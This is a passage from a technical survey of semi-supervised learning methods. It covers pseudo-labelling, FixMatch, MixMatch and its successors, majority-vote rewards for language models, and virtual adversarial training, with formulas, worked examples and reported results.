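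| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| With 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

The remedies matter most when labels are few, and their effect depends on the network. With 500 labels and both remedies, a different architecture, a Wide ResNet, still had an error of 29.50%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and random colour changes reduced the error to 10.94%.

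### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, attack the problem differently. They discard uncertain pseudo-labels, and they use one altered copy of an image to choose the label and another to learn from it. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images.
2. Alter the labelled images weakly, by a random shift of up to 12.5% and, except for digits, a random horizontal flip. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy, ℓₛ.
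3. Alter each unlabelled image u weakly in the same way and compute the model's prediction q for it.
4. If the largest probability in q is at least 0.95, take its class as a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise, count the image's loss as zero in this step.
5. Make a strongly altered copy of u, using randomly chosen distortions followed by Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. Compute the cross-entropy of the model's prediction for this copy against the pseudo-label.
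6. Average these losses over all 448 unlabelled images, including the skipped ones, to obtain ℓᵤ. Update the parameters to reduce ℓₛ + ℓᵤ.

Training repeats this about a million times. It uses no schedule like Lee's α(t), because few images pass the threshold at first, which already keeps the weight of the unlabelled loss low. If 45 of the 448 images pass, the loss has about a tenth of its full weight.

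The strong alteration gives the model something to learn. If the model trained on the same copy that produced the label, any image that passed the threshold would already have a loss below −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05 and would hardly change the parameters. But if the model gives the same class a probability of only 0.3 on the strongly altered copy, the loss is 1.2. FixMatch therefore combines pseudo-labelling with consistency regularisation.

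Sohn and colleagues ran the competing methods in the same code. On CIFAR-10, the test errors in per cent were:

| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | not reported | 49.78 | 16.09 |
| MixMatch (sharpened soft labels) | 47.54 | 11.05 | 6.42 |
| FixMatch | 11.39 | 5.07 | 4.31 |

Replacing the strong alteration with a weak one made accuracy peak at 45% and then fall to 12%, close to chance. Training diverged when strongly altered images were also used to choose the labels. On one 250-label split, a low confidence threshold admitted more pseudo-labels but raised the error by more than 1.5 points, so the quality of the pseudo-labels mattered more than their number.

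FixMatch still depends heavily on which images are labelled. Sohn and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with a single labelled image per class, and accuracy ranged from 49% to 85% across four random choices of these ten images. Median accuracy was 78% with the most typical images, but accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of chance, with the most unusual ones.

### Adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold admits many wrong labels if it is low and discards most of the data if it is high (Liu, He and Liu, 2026, *CoVar*). Its effect also differs between classes. If the model is slow to become confident about cats, few cat images pass a threshold of 0.95, so the model gets little extra training on the class that needs it most.

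FlexMatch (2021) and FreeMatch (2023) therefore use thresholds that adapt to each class, which lets them train on images that FixMatch would ignore, especially early in training. SoftMatch (2023) is also designed to balance the quantity and quality of pseudo-labels.

Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, compared three of these methods using pre-trained vision transformers. They also measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across predictions grouped by confidence. All figures are percentages.

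| Method | CIFAR-100, 200 labels: error | Calibration error | STL-10, 100 labels: error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 31.28 | 27.77 | 8.06 | 5.83 |
| FlexMatch | 28.27 | 21.95 | 8.35 | 5.85 |
| FreeMatch | 23.92 | 18.27 | 8.83 | 5.24 |

Adaptive thresholds helped considerably on CIFAR-100 with two labels per class, but did not reduce the error on STL-10 with ten labels per class. They also do not remove confirmation bias. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that the accuracy of FlexMatch's final pseudo-labels drops abruptly as the number of labels per class falls from 20 to 2.

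### Why confidence is a poor guide

All these methods select pseudo-labels by confidence, but scaling up the logits can raise confidence without changing any decision. Tripling the cat photograph's logits raises the probability of "cat" from 0.665 to 0.9503, just above FixMatch's threshold, although the model is no more likely to be right.

Training on pseudo-labels tends to enlarge logits in this way. In an STL-10 experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the logits for one class of images ranged from about −7 to 10 after ordinary supervised training and from −10 to 15 with FreeMatch. The calibration errors above are a consequence. FixMatch classified 68.7% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 96.5%, so a threshold of 0.95 could hardly separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

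Mishra and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to minimising min-entropy. After the early part of training, the model predicted the same class for the weakly and strongly altered copies of more than 80% of the selected images. For those images, the FixMatch loss equals the min-entropy of the prediction on the strongly altered copy. They argue that minimising min-entropy is worse than minimising Shannon entropy, because it pushes undecided predictions hard towards a single class and so locks in early errors.

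The two-class gradients only partly support this argument. The min-entropy has a larger gradient than Shannon entropy for undecided predictions, but a smaller one above p ≈ 0.78. It can therefore better explain why early mistakes persist than why confident predictions become even more confident.

When an image's two copies receive the same class, their remedy penalises any gap larger than a fixed margin between the top logit and another logit. Across three methods and six settings, the penalty lowered the calibration error in all 18 cases and the classification error in 16. On CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, FixMatch's calibration error fell from 27.77% to 21.56%, which is still large.

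CoVar adds a second signal, the spread of probability among the classes that did not win. Consider two predictions over three classes, (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.96, 0.04, 0.00). Both pass a threshold of 0.95, but the second has a single clear competitor. Liu and colleagues derive an approximate loss for K classes:

−log p + (K − 1)² v / (2(1 − p))

Here p is the largest probability and v is the variance of the others. The loss is 0.041 for the first prediction and 0.061 for the second, so CoVar treats the first as more reliable. The method uses both p and v to sort predictions into reliable and unreliable groups, without a hand-set threshold, and weights each image accordingly. Liu and colleagues report clear gains in labelling the individual pixels of photographs, and competitive or lower error rates in ordinary image classification. But p and v come from the same prediction, so a confident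 but wrong prediction with no close competitor will still be classed as reliable.

### Language models trained on their own answers

Language models can generate pseudo-labels by voting. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 answers to each question from the model and take the most common one as the label. They then train the model on 32 of those answers by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for the rest. The questions come from the test set, but the method never uses the correct answers.

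Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. But its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

A smaller model, trained on questions from the AMC competition, ended with an accuracy more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the labels improving along with the model. This is an advantage of moving targets, since a model trained only on its first set of labels would not benefit from better ones.

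More surprisingly, training on AIME worked although only 37% of the initial labels were correct. Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. Suppose ten sampled answers include one correct answer, two copies of the same wrong answer, and seven other wrong answers, all different. The repeated answer wins the vote, but the seven other wrong answers correctly receive a reward of 0, so 70% of the rewards are correct. On AIME, where the model's wrong answers varied widely, 92% of the rewards were initially correct.

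But *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem that counting rewards hides. The weaker the majority, the harder training pushes towards each answer in it, because the training algorithm, GRPO, rescales the rewards within each group of answers. If a fraction f of the answers receives a reward of 1, each of those gets the weight √((1 − f)/f). In the example f is 0.2, so each copy of the winning wrong answer gets a weight of +2, while the correct answer gets −0.5.

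Yan and colleagues therefore reward the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and unusually uncertain. On Minerva, another reasoning benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 10.1%. With TTRL and 32 sampled answers, it peaked at 14.5% and then deteriorated, while the selective version reached 41.6%. The selective version doesn't always do better. Qwen2.5-3B scored slightly higher on Minerva with TTRL, at 31.6% against 29.5%.

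Neither a vote threshold nor more votes can detect a strong majority for the wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Extra samples make the vote more reliable if the model is right more than half the time, but if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 68% of votes with five samples and 98% with 101.

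Wang and colleagues also compared TTRL with RENT, a 2025 method by Prabhudesai and colleagues that rewards a language model for certainty, much as entropy minimisation does for a classifier. They tested five models on six benchmarks and reported accuracy at the end of training, which penalises methods that improve at first and then fail. Four of the 30 combinations are shown here, in per cent:

| Model | Benchmark | Before | TTRL | RENT |
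|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AMC | 22.0 | 33.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 39.5 | 10.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AMC | 43.1 | 52.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 72.4 | 76.1 | collapsed |

TTRL improved on the original model in 23 of the 30 combinations, while RENT improved on it in seven and collapsed in 11. Voting is therefore the safer signal, but it can still fail. The smallest model started with higher accuracy on MMLU-Pro than on AMC, yet TTRL helped it on AMC and ruined it on MMLU-Pro. This may be because MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so wrong answers cannot vary as much as they do on AIME.

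Agreement among a model's answers can be an excellent guide to correctness when the questions are easy for the model. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, He, Liu and Sanchez (2026) kept only the answers on which repeated samples largely agreed, and 91% to 100% of these were correct on four sets of arithmetic problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that, on harder questions, rewards derived from the model itself eventually led to collapse in every setting tested. These rewards reinforce the answers a model is already most likely to give, so they help only while its confidence matches its accuracy. The paper recommends basing rewards on checks that don't rely on the model's confidence.

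## Label sharpening and MixMatch

A hard pseudo-label keeps only the top class of a prediction, while label sharpening keeps the other classes in the target but gives them less weight. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used sharpening in *MixMatch*, a semi-supervised method that had an error of 11% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, compared with 36% for the best competing method.

### The sharpening formula

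To sharpen a prediction p, raise each class probability to the power 1/T and divide by the sum so that the results again add up to one:

Sharpen(p, T)ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

T is the temperature. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so sharpening squares each probability and divides by the sum of the squares. The prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.36, 0.09, 0.01) divided by 0.46, which is about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02).

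| Temperature T | cat | dog | horse | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.23 |
| towards 0 (hard pseudo-label) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sharpening has the same effect as dividing the logits by T, so at T = 0.5 the target is the prediction the model would make if its logits were twice as large. The order of the classes stays the same, so if the model wrongly gives "cat" the highest probability, the sharpened target gives it an even higher one.

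A sharpened target also quickly approaches a hard label if we keep recomputing it from the model's new predictions. Suppose the model learns to match each target exactly before we sharpen again. At T = 0.5, three rounds of sharpening raise the probability of "cat" from 0.60 to 0.78, then to 0.94 and then to 0.996.

Sharpening at temperature T gives the same target as Grandvalet and Bengio's version of self-training with an entropy weight of λ = 1 − T. If the model trains on its own sharpened prediction with cross-entropy, and the target stays fixed during the update, the gradient is that of

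−T log Σ pᵢ^(1/T)

At T = 1, this loss is zero for every prediction, so it provides no training signal. As T approaches 0, it becomes −log max pᵢ, the pseudo-label loss. At T = 0.5, it is −½ log Σ pᵢ², which falls as the prediction becomes more confident.

With two classes, we can compare the resulting gradients with those of the entropy penalty and of pseudo-labels:

| Logit z | p | Entropy penalty | Pseudo-label | Sharpened target, T = 0.5 |
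|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | −0.025 | −0.475 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.197 | −0.269 | −0.150 |
| 3 | 0.953 | −0.136 | −0.047 | −0.045 |

The sharpened target changes undecided predictions as little as the entropy penalty does, and confident predictions as little as a pseudo-label does. An early guess barely better than chance therefore does much less damage than it would as a hard label.

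### MixMatch step by step

MixMatch combines sharpening with consistency regularisation and mixup, the blending of images and their targets that Arazo and colleagues used against confirmation bias. Each training step starts from equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled images:

1. Alter each labelled image once and each unlabelled image K times, with random flips and crops.
2. Compute the model's prediction for each of the K copies of an unlabelled image, and average them.
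3. Sharpen the average. The result, q, is the guessed label for all K copies.
4. Put all the copies, labelled and unlabelled, into one pool and shuffle it. Give each copy a partner from the pool, draw a random share w from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and replace w by 1 − w if that is larger. Blend the two images and their two targets in the proportions w and 1 − w.
5. Compute the cross-entropy on the blends that started from labelled images and the squared error on those that started from unlabelled ones. Update the parameters to reduce

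   mean cross-entropy + λᵤ · mean of (1/C) Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²

C is the number of classes, q is the blended target and p is the model's prediction for the blended image. No gradient flows through the guessed labels, so training can't lower the loss by changing them and has to move the model's predictions towards them.

Suppose the model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for two augmented copies of an image. The average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and sharpening with a temperature of 0.5 turns it into (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). If mixup then combines this target with the label of a dog image, (0, 1, 0), and gives the sharpened target a weight of w = 0.8, the final target is (0.63, 0.36, 0.02). Sharpening lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59 nats, and mixup raises it to 0.73.

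Taking the larger of w and 1 − w keeps every blend closer to its starting image, so it is clear which loss applies. Some guessed labels still enter the cross-entropy loss, because with K = 2, two thirds of the pool is unlabelled copies, and most labelled images are therefore blended with a partner whose label is a guess. At the default α = 0.75, the partner contributes about 22% of a blend on average.

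Berthelot and colleagues chose squared error for the guessed labels because it is bounded and less sensitive to wrong predictions. The summed squared difference can never exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy can grow without limit. The gradients differ too. Suppose a two-class model is 99% sure of the correct class and the guessed label is entirely wrong. Cross-entropy pushes the logit in the wrong direction with a gradient of 0.99, while the squared error gives 0.04, before any weighting. A bad guess can therefore hardly dislodge a confident correct prediction. (By the same arithmetic, a good guess can hardly dislodge a confident mistake.)

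All the experiments use T = 0.5 and K = 2. The paper recommends α = 0.75 and λᵤ = 100 as starting points for tuning, and uses λᵤ = 75 on CIFAR-10. Because the loss is divided by the number of classes, which is ten, this is equivalent to a weight of 7.5 on the summed squared difference. The weight starts at zero, as in Lee's method, and reaches its full value after 16,000 steps.

### What MixMatch gained

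To make the comparison fair, Berthelot and colleagues ran the older methods on the same network and tuned them again. One of them, Mean Teacher, is a consistency method whose targets come from a running average of the model's past parameters. The CIFAR-10 test errors, in per cent, were:

| Method | 250 labels | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 49.98 | 30.91 | 16.21 |
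| Mixup alone | 47.43 | 25.72 | 13.15 |
| Mean Teacher | 47.32 | 17.32 | 10.36 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 36.03 | 18.68 | 11.05 |
| MixMatch | 11.08 | 7.75 | 6.24 |

With all 50,000 labels, the same network had an error of 4.17%. MixMatch with 250 labels did about as well as the best older method with 4,000. However, the experiments used 5,000 labelled images to choose the settings, 20 times as many as the smallest training set, so someone with only 250 labels could not have tuned the method this way. This matters less for MixMatch than for a method that needs fresh tuning on every dataset, because T and K are fixed.

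On SVHN, a dataset of street-number photographs, unlabelled images more than made up for a lack of labels. With the extra set included, MixMatch had an error of 2.22% using about 604,000 images, only 250 of them labelled. Supervised training on the standard set of 73,257 images, all labelled, gave 2.59%, with 293 times as many labels but roughly an eighth as many images. This may not hold for less uniform data.

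### Which parts matter

The MixMatch paper includes an ablation study, which removes one component at a time and measures the damage. These are CIFAR-10 errors in per cent, with the rise over the full method in percentage points:

| Version | 250 labels | Rise | 4,000 labels | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MixMatch | 11.80 | | 6.00 | |
| No averaging (K = 1) | 17.09 | 5.29 | 8.06 | 2.06 |
| No sharpening (T = 1) | 27.83 | 16.03 | 10.59 | 4.59 |
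| No mixup | 39.11 | 27.31 | 10.97 | 4.97 |
| Mixup among labelled images only | 32.16 | 20.36 | 9.22 | 3.22 |
| Mixup among unlabelled images only | 12.35 | 0.55 | 6.83 | 0.83 |

With only 250 labels, removing sharpening more than doubles the error. Removing mixup increases it even more, and nearly all of mixup's benefit comes from blending the unlabelled images. This fits the confirmation bias explanation, since the labels for those images are the network's own guesses, which may be wrong, and blending makes them harder to memorise. Averaging over more than two copies makes little difference.

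With more labels, a method can do well without sharpening. Interpolation Consistency Training, an earlier method that blends only unlabelled images and does not sharpen, had an error of 38.60% with 250 labels but 6.81% with 4,000, less than a percentage point above MixMatch's. It takes its targets from a running average of parameters, as Mean Teacher does, which may make up for some of the difference.

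A confidence threshold can also replace sharpening. Sohn and colleagues found that varying the temperature in FixMatch made no significant difference with the threshold in place, so they kept hard labels, which have no temperature to tune.

### ReMixMatch

*ReMixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) revises MixMatch in two main ways. It corrects the class balance of the guessed labels, and it trains the model on strongly altered examples instead of weakly altered ones.

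Distribution alignment addresses a weakness of sharpening, which can only reinforce the class the model already rates most likely. ReMixMatch keeps a running average p̃ of the predictions on unlabelled images over the last 128 batches. It multiplies each new prediction by the ratio of the true class frequencies to p̃, rescales the result to sum to one, and then sharpens it.

Suppose cats, dogs and horses are equally common, but the model's average prediction is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so it predicts "cat" too often. Alignment changes an image's prediction from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.35, 0.47, 0.18), which changes the guess from "cat" to "dog". Sharpening then raises "dog" to 0.59. Without alignment, sharpening would have raised "cat" to 0.60.

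The idea goes back to Bridle, Heading and MacKay, who proposed in 1992 maximising the mutual information between a classifier's inputs and outputs. This is equivalent to minimising entropy with the balancing term that guards against collapse, at μ = 1. Alignment needs no extra loss term and doesn't assume that all classes are equally common. It estimates the class frequencies from the labelled images, so it still relies on the unlabelled images having the same mix of classes.

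When Berthelot and colleagues added strong alterations to MixMatch without other changes, training did not converge. They suspect that the predictions for strongly altered copies differ so much that their average is meaningless. ReMixMatch therefore predicts a label from one weakly altered copy and uses it as the target for eight strongly altered ones, a scheme called augmentation anchoring. FixMatch later adopted this scheme with a single strongly altered copy. ReMixMatch sets the strength of the alterations by applying them to labelled images during training and checking how closely the predictions still match the known labels.

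With these changes, the CIFAR-10 error with 250 labels fell from 11.08% to 6.27%. An ablation on a single set of 250 labels gave these errors:

| Version | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Full ReMixMatch | 5.94 |
| No distribution alignment | 7.28 |
| One strongly altered copy instead of eight | 7.32 |
| No strong alterations | 12.51 |
| Squared error on guessed labels | 17.28 |

The last row is surprising because MixMatch used squared error to protect against bad guesses. A likely reason is that the model often makes confident but wrong predictions on strongly altered copies, and squared error hardly corrects these. The weight may also contribute, as ReMixMatch multiplies its unlabelled loss by only 1.5.

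ReMixMatch also trains the network to predict how many quarter turns an image has been rotated. Removing this task lowered accuracy by only 0.14 points with 250 labels, but made the model collapse with 40.

Results with only 40 labels vary a lot. In the original experiments, ReMixMatch's CIFAR-10 error ranged from 10.9% to 19.5% across five choices of labelled images. Sohn and colleagues later reported an average of 19.10%, while Han, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported 9.88% in *RegMixMatch*. On SVHN, the same two papers report 3.34% and 24.04% respectively. Small differences between methods with this few labels mean little unless the results come from the same code and the same labelled images.

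### Mixup against sharpening

Sharpening lowers the entropy of the targets and mixup raises it again, so MixMatch pushes confidence in both directions at once.

*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studied how mixup affects confidence in ordinary supervised learning. The random share is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network almost never trains on an unblended image. It learns to spread its probability over several classes for every input, including clear photographs. On CIFAR-10, mixup raised accuracy from 96.14% to 97.01% but made the network's uncertainty less reliable for telling CIFAR images from unfamiliar ones. With SVHN digits as the unfamiliar images, the detection score (AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) fell from 96.00 to 87.53.

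They fixed this by adding the ordinary cross-entropy on unblended images, which let the network be confident about real photographs and uncertain about blends. Accuracy rose to 97.46% and the detection score to 96.72.

Han and colleagues looked for the same problem in semi-supervised learning. They trained FixMatch with and without mixup and tracked the "purity" of its labels, which they define as the share of unlabelled images whose top probability exceeds a threshold. Mixup lowered both purity and test accuracy. The drop in accuracy is the stronger evidence, because purity measures confidence rather than correctness. *RegMixMatch* (2024), the extended version, reports in an appendix that ReMixMatch's purity stayed lower and fluctuated more than that of FreeMatch, which trains on unblended images, even though ReMixMatch sharpens its labels.

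Two differences between the methods could explain why this result seems to contradict the MixMatch ablation, where removing mixup more than tripled the error. FixMatch already uses strong alterations to keep the network from memorising its guesses, so it needs mixup less. It also discards images below its confidence threshold, so a less confident model learns from fewer images, whereas MixMatch uses every image however uncertain the guess.

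RegMixMatch keeps mixup but adds unblended images, and treats an unlabelled image according to the model's confidence:

- If the top probability passes an adaptive threshold, the model trains on an unblended, strongly altered copy with a hard pseudo-label, as in FixMatch.
- If it exceeds 0.999, the model also trains on a blend with another image above 0.999.
- If it does not exceed 0.999, the model trains on a blend with an image above 0.999 that has the same predicted class. The uncertain image keeps its soft, unsharpened label, and the loss is the squared error.

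The blending of uncertain images exploits the fact that the correct class is often among the model's top two even when its first choice is wrong. On STL-10 with 40 labels, the errors were:

| Version | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RegMixMatch | 11.74 |
| No blending of uncertain images | 12.30 |
| No blended confident images | 15.56 |
| No unblended images | 15.78 |

Blended and unblended images contribute about equally, so the trouble with mixup seems to come from training only on blended images. ReMixMatch had already added an extra loss on one unblended copy of each unlabelled image. Removing that loss raised its error from 5.94% to 6.66%.

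On CIFAR-10 with ten labels, RegMixMatch had an error of 4.35%, compared with 8.07% for FreeMatch and 65.76% for MixMatch. The supervised network in the same comparison had an error of 4.62% with all 50,000 labels. Stronger alterations help supervised training too, and in the ReMixMatch experiments they reduced the fully supervised error from 4.25% to 3.62%, so the comparison doesn't show that ten labels are better than 50,000.

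### Sharpening on graphs and other data

Later papers apply MixMatch's method to other problems. *XMix* (2026) uses it on image collections with many wrong labels. It treats images with suspect labels as unlabelled, guesses their labels from similar images, and blends them with the trusted ones. *AnchorMixGAN* (2026) detects attacks on computer networks. Flips and crops don't apply to traffic records, so it alters a record by replacing one group of fields at a time with generated values. It then averages the predictions, sharpens them and applies mixup.

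Zaz, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Transductive Sharpening*, use the word for a penalty in the loss instead of a change to the targets. Their data are graphs, such as scientific papers linked by citations, in which only some of the nodes have labels. A graph neural network computes a prediction for every node at each training step anyway, so a penalty on the unlabelled nodes costs almost nothing:

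cross-entropy on labelled nodes + λ (mean G on unlabelled nodes − mean G on labelled nodes), with G = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

G is the Gini impurity, which, like Shannon entropy, is zero when the prediction puts all its probability on one class and largest when the prediction is uniform. Lowering G raises Σ pᵢ², and so does training on a target sharpened at T = 0.5. The subtraction on the labelled nodes has the same form as the correction Schmutz and colleagues proposed for the entropy penalty. Here it is meant to prevent overconfidence on the training labels.

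Zaz and colleagues tested the penalty on 13 datasets with three kinds of graph network. The largest gains were on CiteSeer, a citation graph, where accuracy rose from 72.68% to 75.18% with one network and from 69.60% to 74.96% with another. With λ fixed at 0.25, accuracy changed by less than half a point on the four datasets where it was already above 93%, and the largest loss on any dataset was 1.98 points. Values of λ above 0.5 lowered accuracy more often. Removing the correction on labelled nodes made little consistent difference, so the gains appear to come mainly from the correction on unlabelled nodes.

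Ordinary self-training, tuned separately for each case, was more accurate than the penalty with fixed λ in nine of 15 comparisons, but a single run took two to three times as long. The choice of entropy rarely mattered. The one exception was on the Roman-Empire dataset, where replacing the Gini impurity with Shannon entropy lowered one network's accuracy by an average of 26 points, with a standard deviation of 44 points, so at least one run probably failed completely.

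## Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) uses the model itself to search for the small alteration to an image that most changes the model's prediction. FixMatch and MixMatch instead use distortions chosen by hand, such as crops and flips. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) added an entropy penalty and further experiments.

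### The smoothness loss

Ordinary adversarial training looks for a perturbation r that moves the prediction away from the true label. An unlabelled image has no known label, so VAT substitutes the model's current prediction, which serves as a "virtual" label:

r* = the r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε that maximises KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) )

smoothness loss = KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r*) )

Suppose the altered cat photograph, which the model classifies as a dog, is the one within the bound that changes the prediction most. The loss is then 0.42, and training moves the prediction for the altered photograph back towards (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Training would do the same if the animal really were a dog, because the loss measures only how closely the two predictions agree.

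Correct classes have to come from the labelled images, through the cross-entropy in the full objective:

mean cross-entropy on labelled images + α · mean smoothness loss on all images

Miyato and colleagues showed how the two terms interact using eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. At first the decision boundary ran through the clusters, and the smoothness loss was highest for the points beside it. Training pushed the boundary out of the clusters, and the model then gave the unlabelled points the same class as the labelled points in their cluster.

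Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) give VAT a theoretical basis in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*. They consider classifiers that fit the labelled data and whose decisions stay the same under small perturbations wherever one class is clearly the most probable. Under a formal version of the cluster assumption, such a classifier approaches the best possible one exponentially fast as the number of labelled examples grows. VAT only approximates such a classifier, because it measures changes in the prediction by KL divergence instead of counting changes of class, and it checks only one perturbation per image.

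### Finding the perturbation with one extra gradient

FGSM finds its perturbation from the gradient of the loss at the original image. VAT can't do this, because the gradient of its loss is zero there. At r = 0 the two predictions are identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum. The calculation confirms it:

∇ᵣ KL = −Σ pᵢ ∇ log pᵢ = −Σ ∇pᵢ = −∇(Σ pᵢ) = −∇1 = 0

For small r, the second-order term therefore dominates:

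KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) ) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to r, evaluated at r = 0. It describes how sharply the divergence curves upwards in each direction. The curvature is greatest along the leading eigenvector u, which has eigenvalue λ₁, so the best perturbation is εu and the loss is about ½ε²λ₁. Doubling a small ε therefore has the same effect as quadrupling α, which is why Miyato and colleagues could fix α at 1 and tune only ε.

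For a CIFAR image, H has 3,072² ≈ 9.4 million entries, and computing its eigenvectors for every image would take far too long. Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector with less computation. It starts from a random unit vector d, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication by H scales the component of d along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If two eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and d starts with equal components along both eigenvectors, the ratio between the components becomes 4:1 after one iteration and 16:1 after two.

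VAT also avoids computing H. If we move from r = 0 to r = ξd, where ξ is tiny, the gradient changes from zero to about ξHd. So

Hd ≈ (1/ξ) · ∇ᵣ KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) ) at r = ξd

The rescaling cancels the factor 1/ξ, so one iteration needs only one gradient, which ordinary backpropagation supplies. The experiments use ξ = 10⁻⁶. A training step looks like this:

```
p = predict(x)                     # clean prediction: constant
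d = random unit vector
repeat K times:                    # K = 1 is usual
    g = gradient over r of KL(p || predict(x + r)) at r = ξ·d
    d = g / length(g)
r = ε·d                            # perturbation: constant
loss = cross_entropy(labelled batch)
       + α · mean KL(p || predict(x + r))
update θ with the gradient of loss
```

(The algorithm printed in the 2017 paper omits the multiplication by ε, but the derivation includes it.)

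Each parameter update treats the clean prediction p and the perturbation as constants. Fixing p means the update can only move the perturbed prediction towards the clean one. The perturbation also depends on the parameters, but Miyato and colleagues found its derivative so erratic that including it made the regularisation ineffective. Both simplifications improved accuracy on new data. The clean prediction still changes between updates, because each step recomputes it from the updated model.

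With K = 1, a step needs three rounds of backpropagation: one to find the perturbation, one for the smoothness loss and one for the labelled images. More iterations did not reduce the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, which was 14.18% with K = 1, 14.19% with K = 2 and 14.25% with K = 4. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the next, though they warn that this may not hold for other data or models. Having only ten classes also helps, because H then has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues and the first multiplication removes the part of d that lies in the other 3,063 or more dimensions.

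### The binary linear case

With two classes and a linear logit z = wᵀx + b, a perturbation affects the prediction only through the change in the logit, s = wᵀr. For small s the divergence is about ½p(1 − p)s². The largest change within the bound is ε‖w‖, which the perturbation reaches when it is parallel to w. This gives the formula in the 2015 paper:

smoothness loss ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · ε²‖w‖²

For p = 0.9, ‖w‖ = 5 and ε = 0.5, the second-order approximation to the virtual adversarial loss is ½ × 0.09 × 0.25 × 25 ≈ 0.28. The logit is 2.20, so the distance to the boundary is 2.20/5 = 0.44. An attacker who can perturb the input by up to 0.5 can therefore change the class.

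If p approaches 1 while ‖w‖ stays at 5, the estimate correctly goes to zero because the image is moving away from the boundary. But p also approaches 1 if we scale up w and b by the same factor, which moves neither the boundary nor the image. The table shows the estimate in that case, along with the exact divergence for a step of length 0.5 in each direction.

| Factor | p | Estimate | Exact, towards the boundary | Exact, away from it |
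|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 0.0013 | 1.71 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.08 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

The estimate vanishes because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially while ‖w‖² grows only quadratically. The saturated model looks almost perfectly smooth if judged by the curvature at the image, but the same attack still changes its decision, and the exact divergence has risen sixfold.

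VAT trains on the exact divergence at the perturbation it finds, so its loss can still reflect the nearby boundary if the search steps in the right direction. However, the Hessian gives the same second-order estimate for u and −u. In this linear example, the sign depends on the random starting vector, so half of all searches step away from the boundary, where a saturated model has almost no loss. In a real network, the gradient used for the search can also become so small that rounding errors distort it.

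Kim and colleagues fix the sign problem by trying both directions and keeping the one with the larger divergence. They also train the model on artificial points near the boundary, created by taking larger steps in the same direction. Their method matched VAT's accuracy on handwritten digits in a seventh of the training epochs, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that reduction came from choosing the sign.

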